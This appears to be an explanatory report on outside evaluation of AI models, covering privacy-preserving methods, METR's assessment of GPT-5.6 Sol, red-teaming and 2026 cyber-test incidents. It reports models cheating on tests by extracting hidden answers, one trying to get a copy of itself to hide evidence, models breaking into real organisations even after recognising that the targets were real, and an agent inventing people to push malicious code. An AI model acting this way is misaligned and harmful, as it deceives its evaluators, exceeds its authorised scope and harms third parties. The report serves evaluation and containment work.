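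OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes the demonstration, and EleutherAI published the same account. The dataset had over 200,000 documents, most of them ordinary web pages. It combined parts of two public collections with a non-public set from the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute). The institute's set had a lot of material about the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus, and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which is harmless in most adults. The organisers chose these three as fairly benign stand-ins for dangerous pathogens.

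A search like this can show whether a model had the chance to learn something dangerous, and it reveals nothing about the model's architecture. The three-person company could therefore agree to one without risking its main secret.

### Who did what

OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets one person write a program that runs on another person's data. The demonstration went as follows:

1. EleutherAI kept the real data on its own systems. The evaluator worked from mock data, which had the same structure but made-up contents.
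2. The evaluator wrote a search program in Python and tested it on the mock data.
3. The evaluator submitted the program to EleutherAI, which could approve it or ask for changes.
4. The approved program ran on the real data, where EleutherAI hosted it.
5. EleutherAI inspected the results and released a summary to the evaluator, without the documents.

The protection depends mostly on step 3. A program that copied whole documents into its results would reveal them to the evaluator, so someone at the developer has to read and understand the code. At the three-person company, that would be one of the founders.

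The evaluator also had to trust EleutherAI, which ran the search and could see the results first. A dishonest developer could run the program on a cleaned copy of the data or leave something out of the summary. OpenMined acknowledges this, and its future work includes proving that the evaluation ran as specified on the promised data.

### What the search found

The program used TF-IDF, a standard way to score how relevant a document is to a search term:

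score(t, d) = tf(t, d) × log(N / df(t))

Here tf is how often term t appears in document d, N is the number of documents, and df is the number that contain t. A rare term counts for more than a common one, and a document that does not contain the term scores zero.

Precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search returned. The last two columns below are estimates that assume exactly 200,000 documents, and they are rough because the published percentages are heavily rounded.

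| Search term | Documents returned | Precision | Recall | Relevant ones found | Relevant ones missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 0.01% | 0.79 | 0.79 | about 16 | about 4 |
| RSV | 0.03% | 0.11 | 0.60 | about 7 | about 4 |
| influenza | 0.03% | 0.21 | 0.57 | about 13 | about 10 |

A recall of 0.57 means the search missed 43% of the relevant influenza documents. A precision of 0.11 means about eight of every nine documents returned for "RSV" were false alarms. Some of these may be ordinary web pages that use RSV to mean the Revised Standard Version of the Bible. The organisers also counted only the known dangerous documents as relevant, so an influenza search hit on a news story about a flu season presumably counted as a false alarm.

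The percentages add up to about 140 documents, but OpenMined reports that the evaluation flagged roughly 60. Both figures can be right only if the three lists overlap almost completely, and OpenMined's account does not explain the difference.

OpenMined says the aim was a yes-or-no answer on whether the data contained the organisms, and modest recall may be enough for that. If a dataset held five relevant documents and the search had an independent 57% chance of finding each, it would miss all five only about 1.5% of the time. But a search tends to miss different documents for the same reason. For example, a search for "influenza" will miss every document that only says "flu". Finding nothing is therefore much weaker evidence than a hit.

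The organisers could calculate recall because they knew which documents were dangerous, but an evaluator of a real company's data wouldn't know. OpenMined advises first measuring how well the search works on other data. The research group could also write 20 documents itself, ask the company to mix them into its data, and count how many the search finds.

### Why both sides have something to hide

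The demonstration protected only the developer. EleutherAI had to read the search program, so it learned exactly what the evaluator was looking for. This matters little for a single search, but a developer who has seen test questions can train its model on them before the evaluator uses them again.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give this conflict a formal definition. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_E what the evaluator needs from the owner. Let P_E and R_M be the same things with the roles reversed. A mutual privacy problem exists when

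P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

The three-person company wants to hide its architecture, which the research group needs to know to understand what it observes. The group, in turn, wants to hide its questions. The company doesn't need the questions themselves, but it needs assurance that the group is staying within the agreed limits, and the obvious way to get that is to watch what the group sends.

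Evaluators may also want to hide their methods. Bucknall and colleagues draw a comparison with Volkswagen, whose cars recognised an official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, then changed how their emission controls worked. An AI developer would not need to detect the test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and it controls the system being tested.

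Telling the developer more about the test could improve the evaluation. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic's staff said they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known the details of the approach. Bucknall and colleagues answer that evaluators could get most of this benefit from better access and information, and that independence may be worth having to rediscover some things. The developer's advice is probably more useful than usual for a new architecture, as RWKV's sensitivity to the order of its prompts suggests. As a compromise, the founders can use mock questions to show the group how to prompt the model without seeing the real test.

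### Visits and neutral hosts

The simplest remedy is a supervised visit, where the evaluator works at the company's office and takes no copies away. This needs no special software, but the company has to trust the evaluator not to pass on what they remember. An evaluator who types the questions into the company's computer also has to trust the company not to record them. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) warns that compulsory evaluations behind closed doors might stifle development and erode trust.

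For a small model, a better version might use a computer with no network connection. A model with 150 million parameters takes up about 300 megabytes at two bytes per parameter, so an ordinary laptop can hold it. The company could load the model, the group could load its questions, and both could wipe the disk together after the test. The company would still have to stop the group from opening the model's files.

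The two sides could instead give everything to a third party that both trust. Bucknall and colleagues expect this to be politically difficult with large developers, who would have to give up some control. A small company may be more willing. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, the US standards agency NIST began a programme in July 2026, open to organisations and individuals, that tests submitted models on data their developers have not seen. It starts with models that handle images and text, on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it does not yet test whether a chatbot is dangerous.

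### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave replaces the trusted third party with a chip. The chip encrypts everything a program holds in memory, so even the machine's owner cannot read it. It also produces a signed list of fingerprints, one for each layer of software running on it. The signature depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer built into the chip. Before sending in its files, each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of software it has examined, a process called attestation.

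OpenMined ran a trial evaluation in a secure enclave in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, and the institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call, of which only 1 minute and 11 seconds was spent moving files and computing. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) adds that the enclave produced certificates proving that it had run only the code both sides had approved. But the evaluator could see the model's whole architecture, and neither side had a real secret to protect.

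In early 2025 Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to protect both sides' data, but did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a more serious trial in Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. This was the pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are secret.

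AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested it with prompts that the benchmarking group MLCommons had held in reserve and that no model had processed. The prompts covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The model ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud, and AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

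The technical report *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the procedure works on a real commercial model, but it gives no scores from either test, so readers cannot learn from it how safe that model is. Staff of Google, OpenMined, AVERI, MLCommons and the Singapore institute wrote the report together, so it is the participants' own account of their success.

### How the enclave handles secret code

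The developer has to send in the code that runs the model as well as the weights, and that code contains the design. Trask and colleagues propose that the developer redact the sensitive parts and that software check what the hidden parts do. The hidden parts may call only functions on an agreed list, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers, and none of them can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code cannot leak the questions, without learning how it combines those functions.

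In the pilot, AVERI could not inspect all the code because Google's model relied on Google's own software, and the team judged that rewriting it with public functions would take too much work. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Trask and colleagues also report that outsiders cannot rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. An enclave normally protects its users from the company that runs the cloud, but here that company was Google, the developer AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from. The pilot made cheating much harder, but AVERI still had to trust Google more than the phrase "cryptographic guarantees" suggests.

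The three-person company could do better in some respects, because it would rent the machine from a cloud company with no stake in the result and its model would fit easily on one chip. If the founders wrote the model with standard public functions, the agreed list might cover all of it. But new architectures often need their own low-level code to run fast, as RWKV and SubQ do. That code would fall outside the list until someone the research group trusts had read it.

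The list also does not stop hidden code from cheating on the test. A program can use only ordinary arithmetic and still switch to cautious answers when a prompt looks like a test. As with a formal proof, the group should at least check that the fingerprints match the product's. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each model version an arbitrary identifier for this purpose, one that would reveal nothing about how the model works.

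The method slows computation by less than 5%. Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code review now take most of the effort. NIST has begun working with OpenMined on private evaluations, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*. NIST says the research will inform voluntary standards, which might eventually spare a small developer from negotiating each step itself.

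### Hashed answers

With a hashmark, the developer never hands over the model. Experts write questions on a dangerous subject and put each answer through a hash function, which turns any text into a fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse. An auditor collects the fingerprints, discards questions where the experts' fingerprints differ, and publishes the remaining questions and fingerprints without revealing the correct answers about, say, bioweapons. A developer can then put its model's answers through the same function and count the matches.

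Bricman makes the function slow to stop people from guessing. With his example settings, one hash takes about a minute on one core of a home computer. Scoring 1,000 answers would then take about 17 hours, which is tolerable. Someone who knew that the answer was one of 10,000 chemicals could try them all in a week, or in under two hours with 100 cores. Using a language model to rank the most likely answers would shorten the search further. The method therefore works best for questions with obscure answers.

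The answers must also match exactly. "Sulfuric acid" and "sulphuric acid" have different fingerprints, so a model could give the right answer and still get no credit. The questions are public and may draw attention to dangerous topics. For an outside evaluation, the main weakness is that the developer grades its own model and can report any score it likes, as Bricman acknowledges. Hashmarks would help three founders find out whether their model has dangerous knowledge, but would not help them convince anyone else.

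### Cryptographic proofs of a score

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle close that gap. The company would publish a fingerprint of its weights, run the test on its own machines, and generate a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced the reported score. The research group could check the proof without seeing the weights or the design, or trusting a chip manufacturer.

Bricman treated this as a possibility for the future, since the tools were at an early stage in 2023. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the proposals they reviewed let the model's owner see the whole audit, so the questions are no longer secret afterwards. This would be acceptable for a single test if the company had to publish the model's fingerprint before receiving the questions, because retraining the model on them would change the fingerprint. The group would need new questions for the next version.

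| Remedy | What the evaluator does not see | What the developer does not see | Whom one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved queries, as with EleutherAI | The data | Nothing stays hidden | The developer, to run the query honestly |
| Supervised visit | Whatever the developer keeps off the screen | The questions, if its computer does not record them | Both sides |
| Neutral host | Weights and design | The questions | The host |
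| Secure enclave | Weights; so far only part of the design | Questions and answers | The chip's maker, the cloud company and whoever verifies the attestation |
| Hashmark | The whole model | The correct answers | The developer, to report its score |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Weights and design | Nothing, in the proposals so far | Nobody for the score, but someone must check that the product uses the same weights |

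### What an evaluator can check without learning the design

A developer can let evaluators search the training data and run prompt-and-answer tests, including much ordinary red-teaming, without revealing the architecture.

The research group could do part of a scaling analysis itself. It could measure each model's loss in an enclave, on text of its own choosing. It would also need each model's training compute, but it would have to accept the company's figure, because the usual rule for estimating compute may not hold for an unknown design.

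Studying a model's internals usually reveals more about its architecture than prompting it does. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes black-box access as revealing nothing about the architecture, grey-box access as revealing a limited amount, and white-box access as revealing all of it. An enclave might let the group study the internals while learning less about the architecture. The group could send in a program that trains a probe on the model's activations and releases only the probe's accuracy, so nobody in the group would need to know which component produced the activations. The group would still learn something about the number and size of the layers, and would find it hard to explain a surprising result. This method remains untested, because the pilots of 2024 and 2026 only involved sending prompts and collecting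 answers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that would hide the architecture from the evaluator and the test from the developer, and reveal only the result.

Ablation is even harder. The company could provide numbered switches that each turn off one unnamed part, and let the group choose which to use. But the group could not tell whether the list was complete or whether each part's replacement was fair. For Sapient's model, a list with the two modules but not the outer loop would have hidden the part that mattered most.

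Code review, most formal verification and the search for attacks that exploit the design all require access to the design. These are the outside checks that an unfamiliar architecture most needs, so even with the privacy tools available today, someone outside the company still needs to read the design.

Two members of the research group could study the architecture at the company's office under a confidentiality agreement and suggest which attacks to try, while their colleagues ran secret questions in an enclave without learning how the model works. The company would then have to trust two outsiders with its design instead of ten. But if those two overlooked a flaw, their colleagues wouldn't know enough about the design to notice it.

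## Red-teaming unreleased models, and the tests of 2026 that reached real companies

A developer can allow ordinary red-teaming without revealing its model's design. But red-teamers often ask a model to attack something, and a badly contained test can harm people who don't know about it. In 2026, models from four large developers got into real organisations' systems during tests by an outside firm. A research group testing an unfamiliar model has to plan how to contain it as well as how to measure it.

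### METR's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol

In late June METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could query the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the notes it writes before answering. OpenAI answered a questionnaire about risk and provided a guide to its Codex harness, the software that lets the model run commands and use tools. METR's access, which didn't include weights or activations, was close to the lowest of Charnock and colleagues' Access Levels. METR doesn't say how long it had for the assessment. It worked under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI review the assessment before publication.

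METR concentrated on what the model could do rather than on what it was inclined to do, because it thinks ability is the main limit on how much damage an out-of-control model could cause today. Its measure is the 50% time horizon. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR set the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. Evaluators then fit a curve to the results, of the form

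P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures difficulty in human working hours, not how long the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

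GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on its standard harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated such attempts.

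| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

To see how one set of runs can give such different answers, suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of each length.

| Task length | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheating attempts |
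|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 hours | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 16 hours | 3 | 1 | 6 |

Counting cheating as failure gives success rates of 90%, 60% and 30%, and a horizon of about 6 hours. Counting it as success gives rates of 90%, 80% and 90%, which barely fall, so the curve gives an enormous horizon or none. Excluding the cheating attempts gives rates of 90%, 75% and 75%, which puts the horizon somewhere beyond the longest task, but the last rate comes from only four attempts.

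METR had the same trouble. When it left out the cheating, it had no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate fell far outside the range in which it trusts its tasks. The standard method gives the most plausible number, roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, but it may be too low because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. METR adds that the prompt and the exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats. It considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

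METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the Critical threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, which both suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That inference is reasonable for the latest model in a long series, but the research group couldn't make it about the three-person company's model, which belongs to no series and may have no other scores.

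METR took some reassurance from how openly the model cheated, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. OpenAI had avoided training the model to make its chain of thought look good, monitored its own staff's use of the model, and told METR about incidents, including some in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR would worry more about a later model that showed far fewer such tendencies, since it might have learned to hide them, and an ordinary pre-release evaluation can't determine whether it has without deep access to the developer's internal systems. The reassurance depends on OpenAI's monitoring, so it would not apply to a developer that has none.

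### How a red-team exercise runs

Red-teamers begin with a threat model, a description of who might do harm with the system and how. Irregular, a security firm that tests models for several of the largest AI developers, gives an example in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. In one of its evaluations, the threat is a malicious employee at a medium-sized company who wants sensitive data from a production database. Irregular and its clients had both identified this as a realistic danger.

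The team then turns the threat into tasks that it can run and score. In cybersecurity, the task is usually a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the evaluator hides secret information on a simulated network and asks the model to break in and retrieve it. Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations before a release and usually has 48 to 72 hours to deliver. It tests the new model alongside at least one other, which helps the developer see how much danger the new one would add.

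The next step is elicitation, in which the team removes filters, improves the prompts, supplies tools, and lets the model try again. This measures what the model can do, so the team also needs separate tests with the safeguards on to measure how well they work. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, but that would be no reassurance about a copy that ran without them.

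The team should set the scoring rules, including what counts as cheating, before the first run. There is a case for reporting scores on dangerous skills both with and without cheating, since a criminal doesn't care whether the model followed the rules. But finding the answer in a badly hidden file shows only that the model can exploit that particular test.

Finally, people and software read the transcripts, the records of everything the model wrote and did. METR could produce three estimates only because it had looked for cheating. Reviewing transcripts is slow. Irregular says the problems in its own tests usually appeared late in a simulation, often after hundreds of steps, and that ordinary security software helps little because it flags nearly everything a model does in a hacking test. OpenAI combined human red-teaming with large-scale automated testing for GPT-5.6. People are probably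 still better at thinking of a new kind of attack, and software at trying thousands of variations on it.

### What 300 clean trials can show

Suppose the research group sends the company's model 300 harmful requests, and it refuses them all. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − p)^300

For p = 1%, this comes to about 5%, so the group can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. More generally, n trials without a failure show that the rate is below about 3/n at the same confidence level, so the group would need 3,000 of them to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

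A failure rate of just under 1% may still be too high. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts against a model that fails 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The bound also holds only for the kind of input the group tried. If all 300 requests were short and in plain English, the result is not evidence about requests in another language or deep inside a long document, and an attacker will look for whatever the group left out. A red team that invents a new attack after every refusal isn't drawing from a fixed population of inputs, so it can't use the formula and can only report what it tried and for how long.

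Trials are often less independent than they look. If the group wrote 30 requests and sent each one ten times, and the model always treats the same request the same way, there are only 30 independent trials and the upper bound on the failure rate is nearly 10%. Reviewers also miss failures. If they catch only half of them, 300 trials with no detected failures put the failure rate below 2%, not 1%.

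### What a new architecture changes

Red-teamers have many attacks that have worked on transformers. A new design may resist most of these and still fail against an attack built for it, as with the diffusion language models, so the research group needs time to look for failures that no one has described.

Elicitation is also likely to be worse. METR had a guide from OpenAI and a harness it had already used on other models. The founders may be the only people who have tried to get good work out of the company's model, and they may have tried only a few kinds of task. Given how sensitive RWKV was to the order of its prompts, the group should first practise on harmless tasks that need the same skills, such as repairing ordinary code before trying to attack any. It should keep adjusting the prompt until the score stops rising, and report how many hours this took.

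The model may have no readable reasoning. Sapient's HRM, for example, writes nothing before its answer. A reviewer could see what such a model did, but not whether it had misunderstood the task, knowingly cheated, or suspected a test. With white-box access, the group could train probes on the model's internal states to recover some of this, but on a new design it would first have to show that the probes worked. METR's argument about open misbehaviour would be hard to apply, because a model that never writes down its plans looks the same whether or not it is hiding them.

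### The tests that reached real organisations

In METR's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol took many of the available routes that the designers had not intended. In other tests that summer, such routes led onto the internet.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, which occurred in six of 141,006 runs and all involved test environments from Irregular.

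Each was a capture-the-flag exercise. Anthropic's prompt told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. In the most serious incident, Irregular had invented a company whose name matched a real web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 struggled to reach the simulated target in four runs, found the real company instead, and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, and Claude used credentials from one of them to go further into a security company's infrastructure. In the third incident, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

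The models reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four runs and continued, reasoning in two of them that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (whether a model's aims and conduct are what its developer intended). That seems a fair description of how each incident began, but less fair for the runs in which Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was real.

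Serious failures can also be rare. These runs had six in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. If the research group ran 300 tests at that rate, it would have a 1.3% chance of seeing at least one such failure, and it would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance. The average is also misleading, because four of the six failures came from a single scenario. The risk in that scenario may have been much higher, and a group that happened to leave it out would have missed most of these failures.

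Irregular told other developers about related incidents. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models broke into a real website that shared a name with a fictional target, and operated the site using credentials it had found. In *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), The Star reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, and cites a report by The Information that the model altered the other company's internal environment. Meta promised a full retrospective, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, describes three cases from May in which Google's Gemini entered companies' systems, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it had found in public, and stopped when it identified the companies as real.

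| Developer | Organisations entered | How the developer learned of it | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three | Its own review, 23 to 24 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | One | Irregular, 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | One | Irregular | 5 August |
| Google | Three | Irregular, late July | 18 September, after a newspaper report |

Google contacted the affected companies. It also notified the authorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended. That is hard to accept, because the model stopped only once it was inside real systems and Irregular did not notify the developers until about two months later.

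Anthropic's incidents had also gone unnoticed, the earliest since April. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of its review and notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two organisations it could reach had noticed the intrusion, so an evaluator can't count on a victim to report one.

Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations but doesn't say how many incidents there were. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that an outside reader cannot test anything in Irregular's account.

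Nobody seems to have checked whether the test machines matched the instructions. In Anthropic's cases, Anthropic's prompt described a sealed environment, but Irregular's environment was open. Anthropic calls this a misunderstanding with Irregular, and a source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Someone who tried to open an ordinary website from a test machine before the first run would probably have found the mistake in a minute.

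### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience in July, though it had deliberately allowed internet access. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. It tested seven models in 122 runs, let them go online to download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability.

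In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. A human maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that several cases came close to causing it and that preventing it depended on human vigilance.

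AISI attributes the behaviour partly to the difficulty of the task and partly to errors in the prompt, which sometimes led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. Yet agents also went out of scope in some runs where they had everything they needed. The prompt listed the networks that agents could attack but included no rules for using the internet. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

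The numbers allow a rough comparison between models. GPT-5.6 Sol's two unauthorised actions came from one run, so the other nine runs with such actions must have come from Mythos 5. That is 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining five models took no unauthorised action in 44 runs. By the formula for clean trials, their combined failure rate could still be as high as 6.6%, and the upper bound for any one of them is much higher.

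Even these figures are valid only if the runs were independent, and they were not. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. When agents can reach a shared space, one failure can cause another, so 122 runs provide less evidence than 122 independent trials would.

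On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and they stopped every run within an hour. The activity had begun on 25 July. General network monitoring caught it, because AISI had no system for watching the evaluation itself. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August. It also notified GitHub, which hosts the open-source project, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind. AISI is now adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It will also check that each task can be solved within the rules and require staff to justify internet access each time.

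Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. That may be true for a model already known to be a capable hacker. For the first tests of an unfamiliar architecture, AISI's new rule seems better. The research group could meet most needs by copying the tools onto the test machines beforehand.

### Who supplies, watches, stops and pays

| Duty | Irregular's tests | AISI's tests | Sensible arrangement for a small developer's model |
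|---|---|---|---|
| Supply the environment | Irregular | AISI | The research group |
| Write the instructions | Anthropic wrote the prompt in its cases; Irregular chose the fictional target | AISI | The group, after the founders explain what prompts the model needs |
| Watch the runs | Neither side closely enough | General security monitoring | A named member of the group, with no other job during the run |
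| Stop the runs | Anthropic halted its evaluations; Irregular disabled the one at fault | AISI | The group by cutting the network, or the company by switching off the model |
| Answer for damage | Unclear | Unclear | The contract must say |

One organisation should own both the environment and the instructions, or at least sign off on them together. Irregular promises to document each set-up more clearly and to recheck fictional names before each run, because someone can register a matching domain after the designers have finished. OpenAI is reviewing how it agrees with outside testers on scope, internet access, monitoring, stop conditions and reporting.

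One person should be able to stop a test alone. The founders can cut off a model running on the company's servers within seconds, but only if someone calls them, and they can't stop a copy held by the research group at all. Either way, the person watching the test needs the authority to end it without a meeting and a rough idea of what normal activity looks like for this model. For a new design, the group would have to learn that from harmless practice runs.

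Nobody has settled who is responsible for damage. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone, which is a good approach to repairs but not an offer to pay. The Record notes that the intrusions could raise questions under computer-misuse and data-protection law, and that the victims had never agreed to be targets. A contract can divide the cost between developer and evaluator, but victims would still have the right to complain about both. Meta blamed the evaluator, but in a letter the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) still questioned Meta's own containment and monitoring, and how it authorises weaker safeguards during tests.

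SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that a client should be able to ask, months after testing, whether its runs used a faulty set-up. Penetration-test contracts already list targets, exclusions and stop conditions, but they assume that the environment works as both sides believe. To answer the client, the evaluator must record the exact configuration of each run.

### What a small developer could not provide

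Much of what limited the damage in 2026 came from large organisations. Anthropic searched 141,006 transcripts and found its three incidents within two days. AISI's security team noticed odd traffic, and colleagues could read the agent's records within minutes. Both organisations also asked METR for an independent review. A company of three could perhaps supply a telephone number and an off switch, but it would have no incident team, and one claim from a harmed third party might bankrupt it.

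Anthropic also says that the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did in these tests. A large developer can switch such safeguards back on when the model should have less freedom in a test. The three founders may never have built any. If so, every test of their model runs without safeguards, and containment is the only protection.

The research group may be little better prepared. Even METR (2026) reported in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, and a first scan of its evaluations found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties. A smaller group that holds the only outside copy of a secret design would be a tempting target with weaker defences. If it hires a firm such as Irregular to supply the test environment,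 it gains experience, but involving a third party risks the kind of misunderstanding that led the 2026 tests to reach real companies.

A small model is easier to contain because the group can run it on a single machine with no network hardware, which is safer than relying on someone to remember to switch off network access. An offline test can't show what the model would do with internet access. The group should say so in its report and advise the company not to connect the model to the internet until someone has tested that separately.

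## When a small developer should call in evaluators, from Magic's policy to the law

A well-contained red-team exercise takes people, machines and weeks of preparation, so a three-person company can't commission one for every model it trains. It needs to set a rule in advance for when to call in outside evaluators. Magic, a startup that builds AI for programmers, published such a rule in 2024. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a fuller template that any developer that trails the leading laboratories can adapt. Several laws also set thresholds, but all are far too high to apply to a company this size.

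### Magic's line at 50%

Magic has its own architecture for reading very long texts and has not published the algorithm. In August 2024 it announced LTM-2-mini, a model that could take in 100 million tokens, or about 10 million lines of code. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Magic said that at this length its method needs roughly one-thousandth as much computation per generated token as the attention in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Magic also said that the Llama model would need 638 of Nvidia's H100 chips to hold one user's text in memory, while its own model would need a small fraction of one.

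Magic's *AGI Readiness Policy* is named for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The policy covers dangers including cyberattacks, automated AI research, and systems that copy themselves and spread without human control. Magic committed to testing for these dangers once a model, at the end of its training, scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, the set of programming-contest problems that Appen later used on SubQ. Testing is also required if Magic's model does significantly better than the best public models on private benchmarks, which the company treats as a sign that it may be moving beyond what existing models can do.

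Once a model crosses either line, Magic must have a full set of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards before it develops the model much further or releases it. Magic promises to halt development until the tests are ready. This promise is stronger than it may look, because a startup that stops training can quickly run out of money.

Outsiders have a modest role in Magic's policy. Magic's engineers run the benchmarks, possibly with external advisers, and experts in each field help design the dangerous-capability tests. If a model crosses a threshold, the engineers tell the company's leadership and board. The company seems to determine the score itself and to decide whether to resume development.

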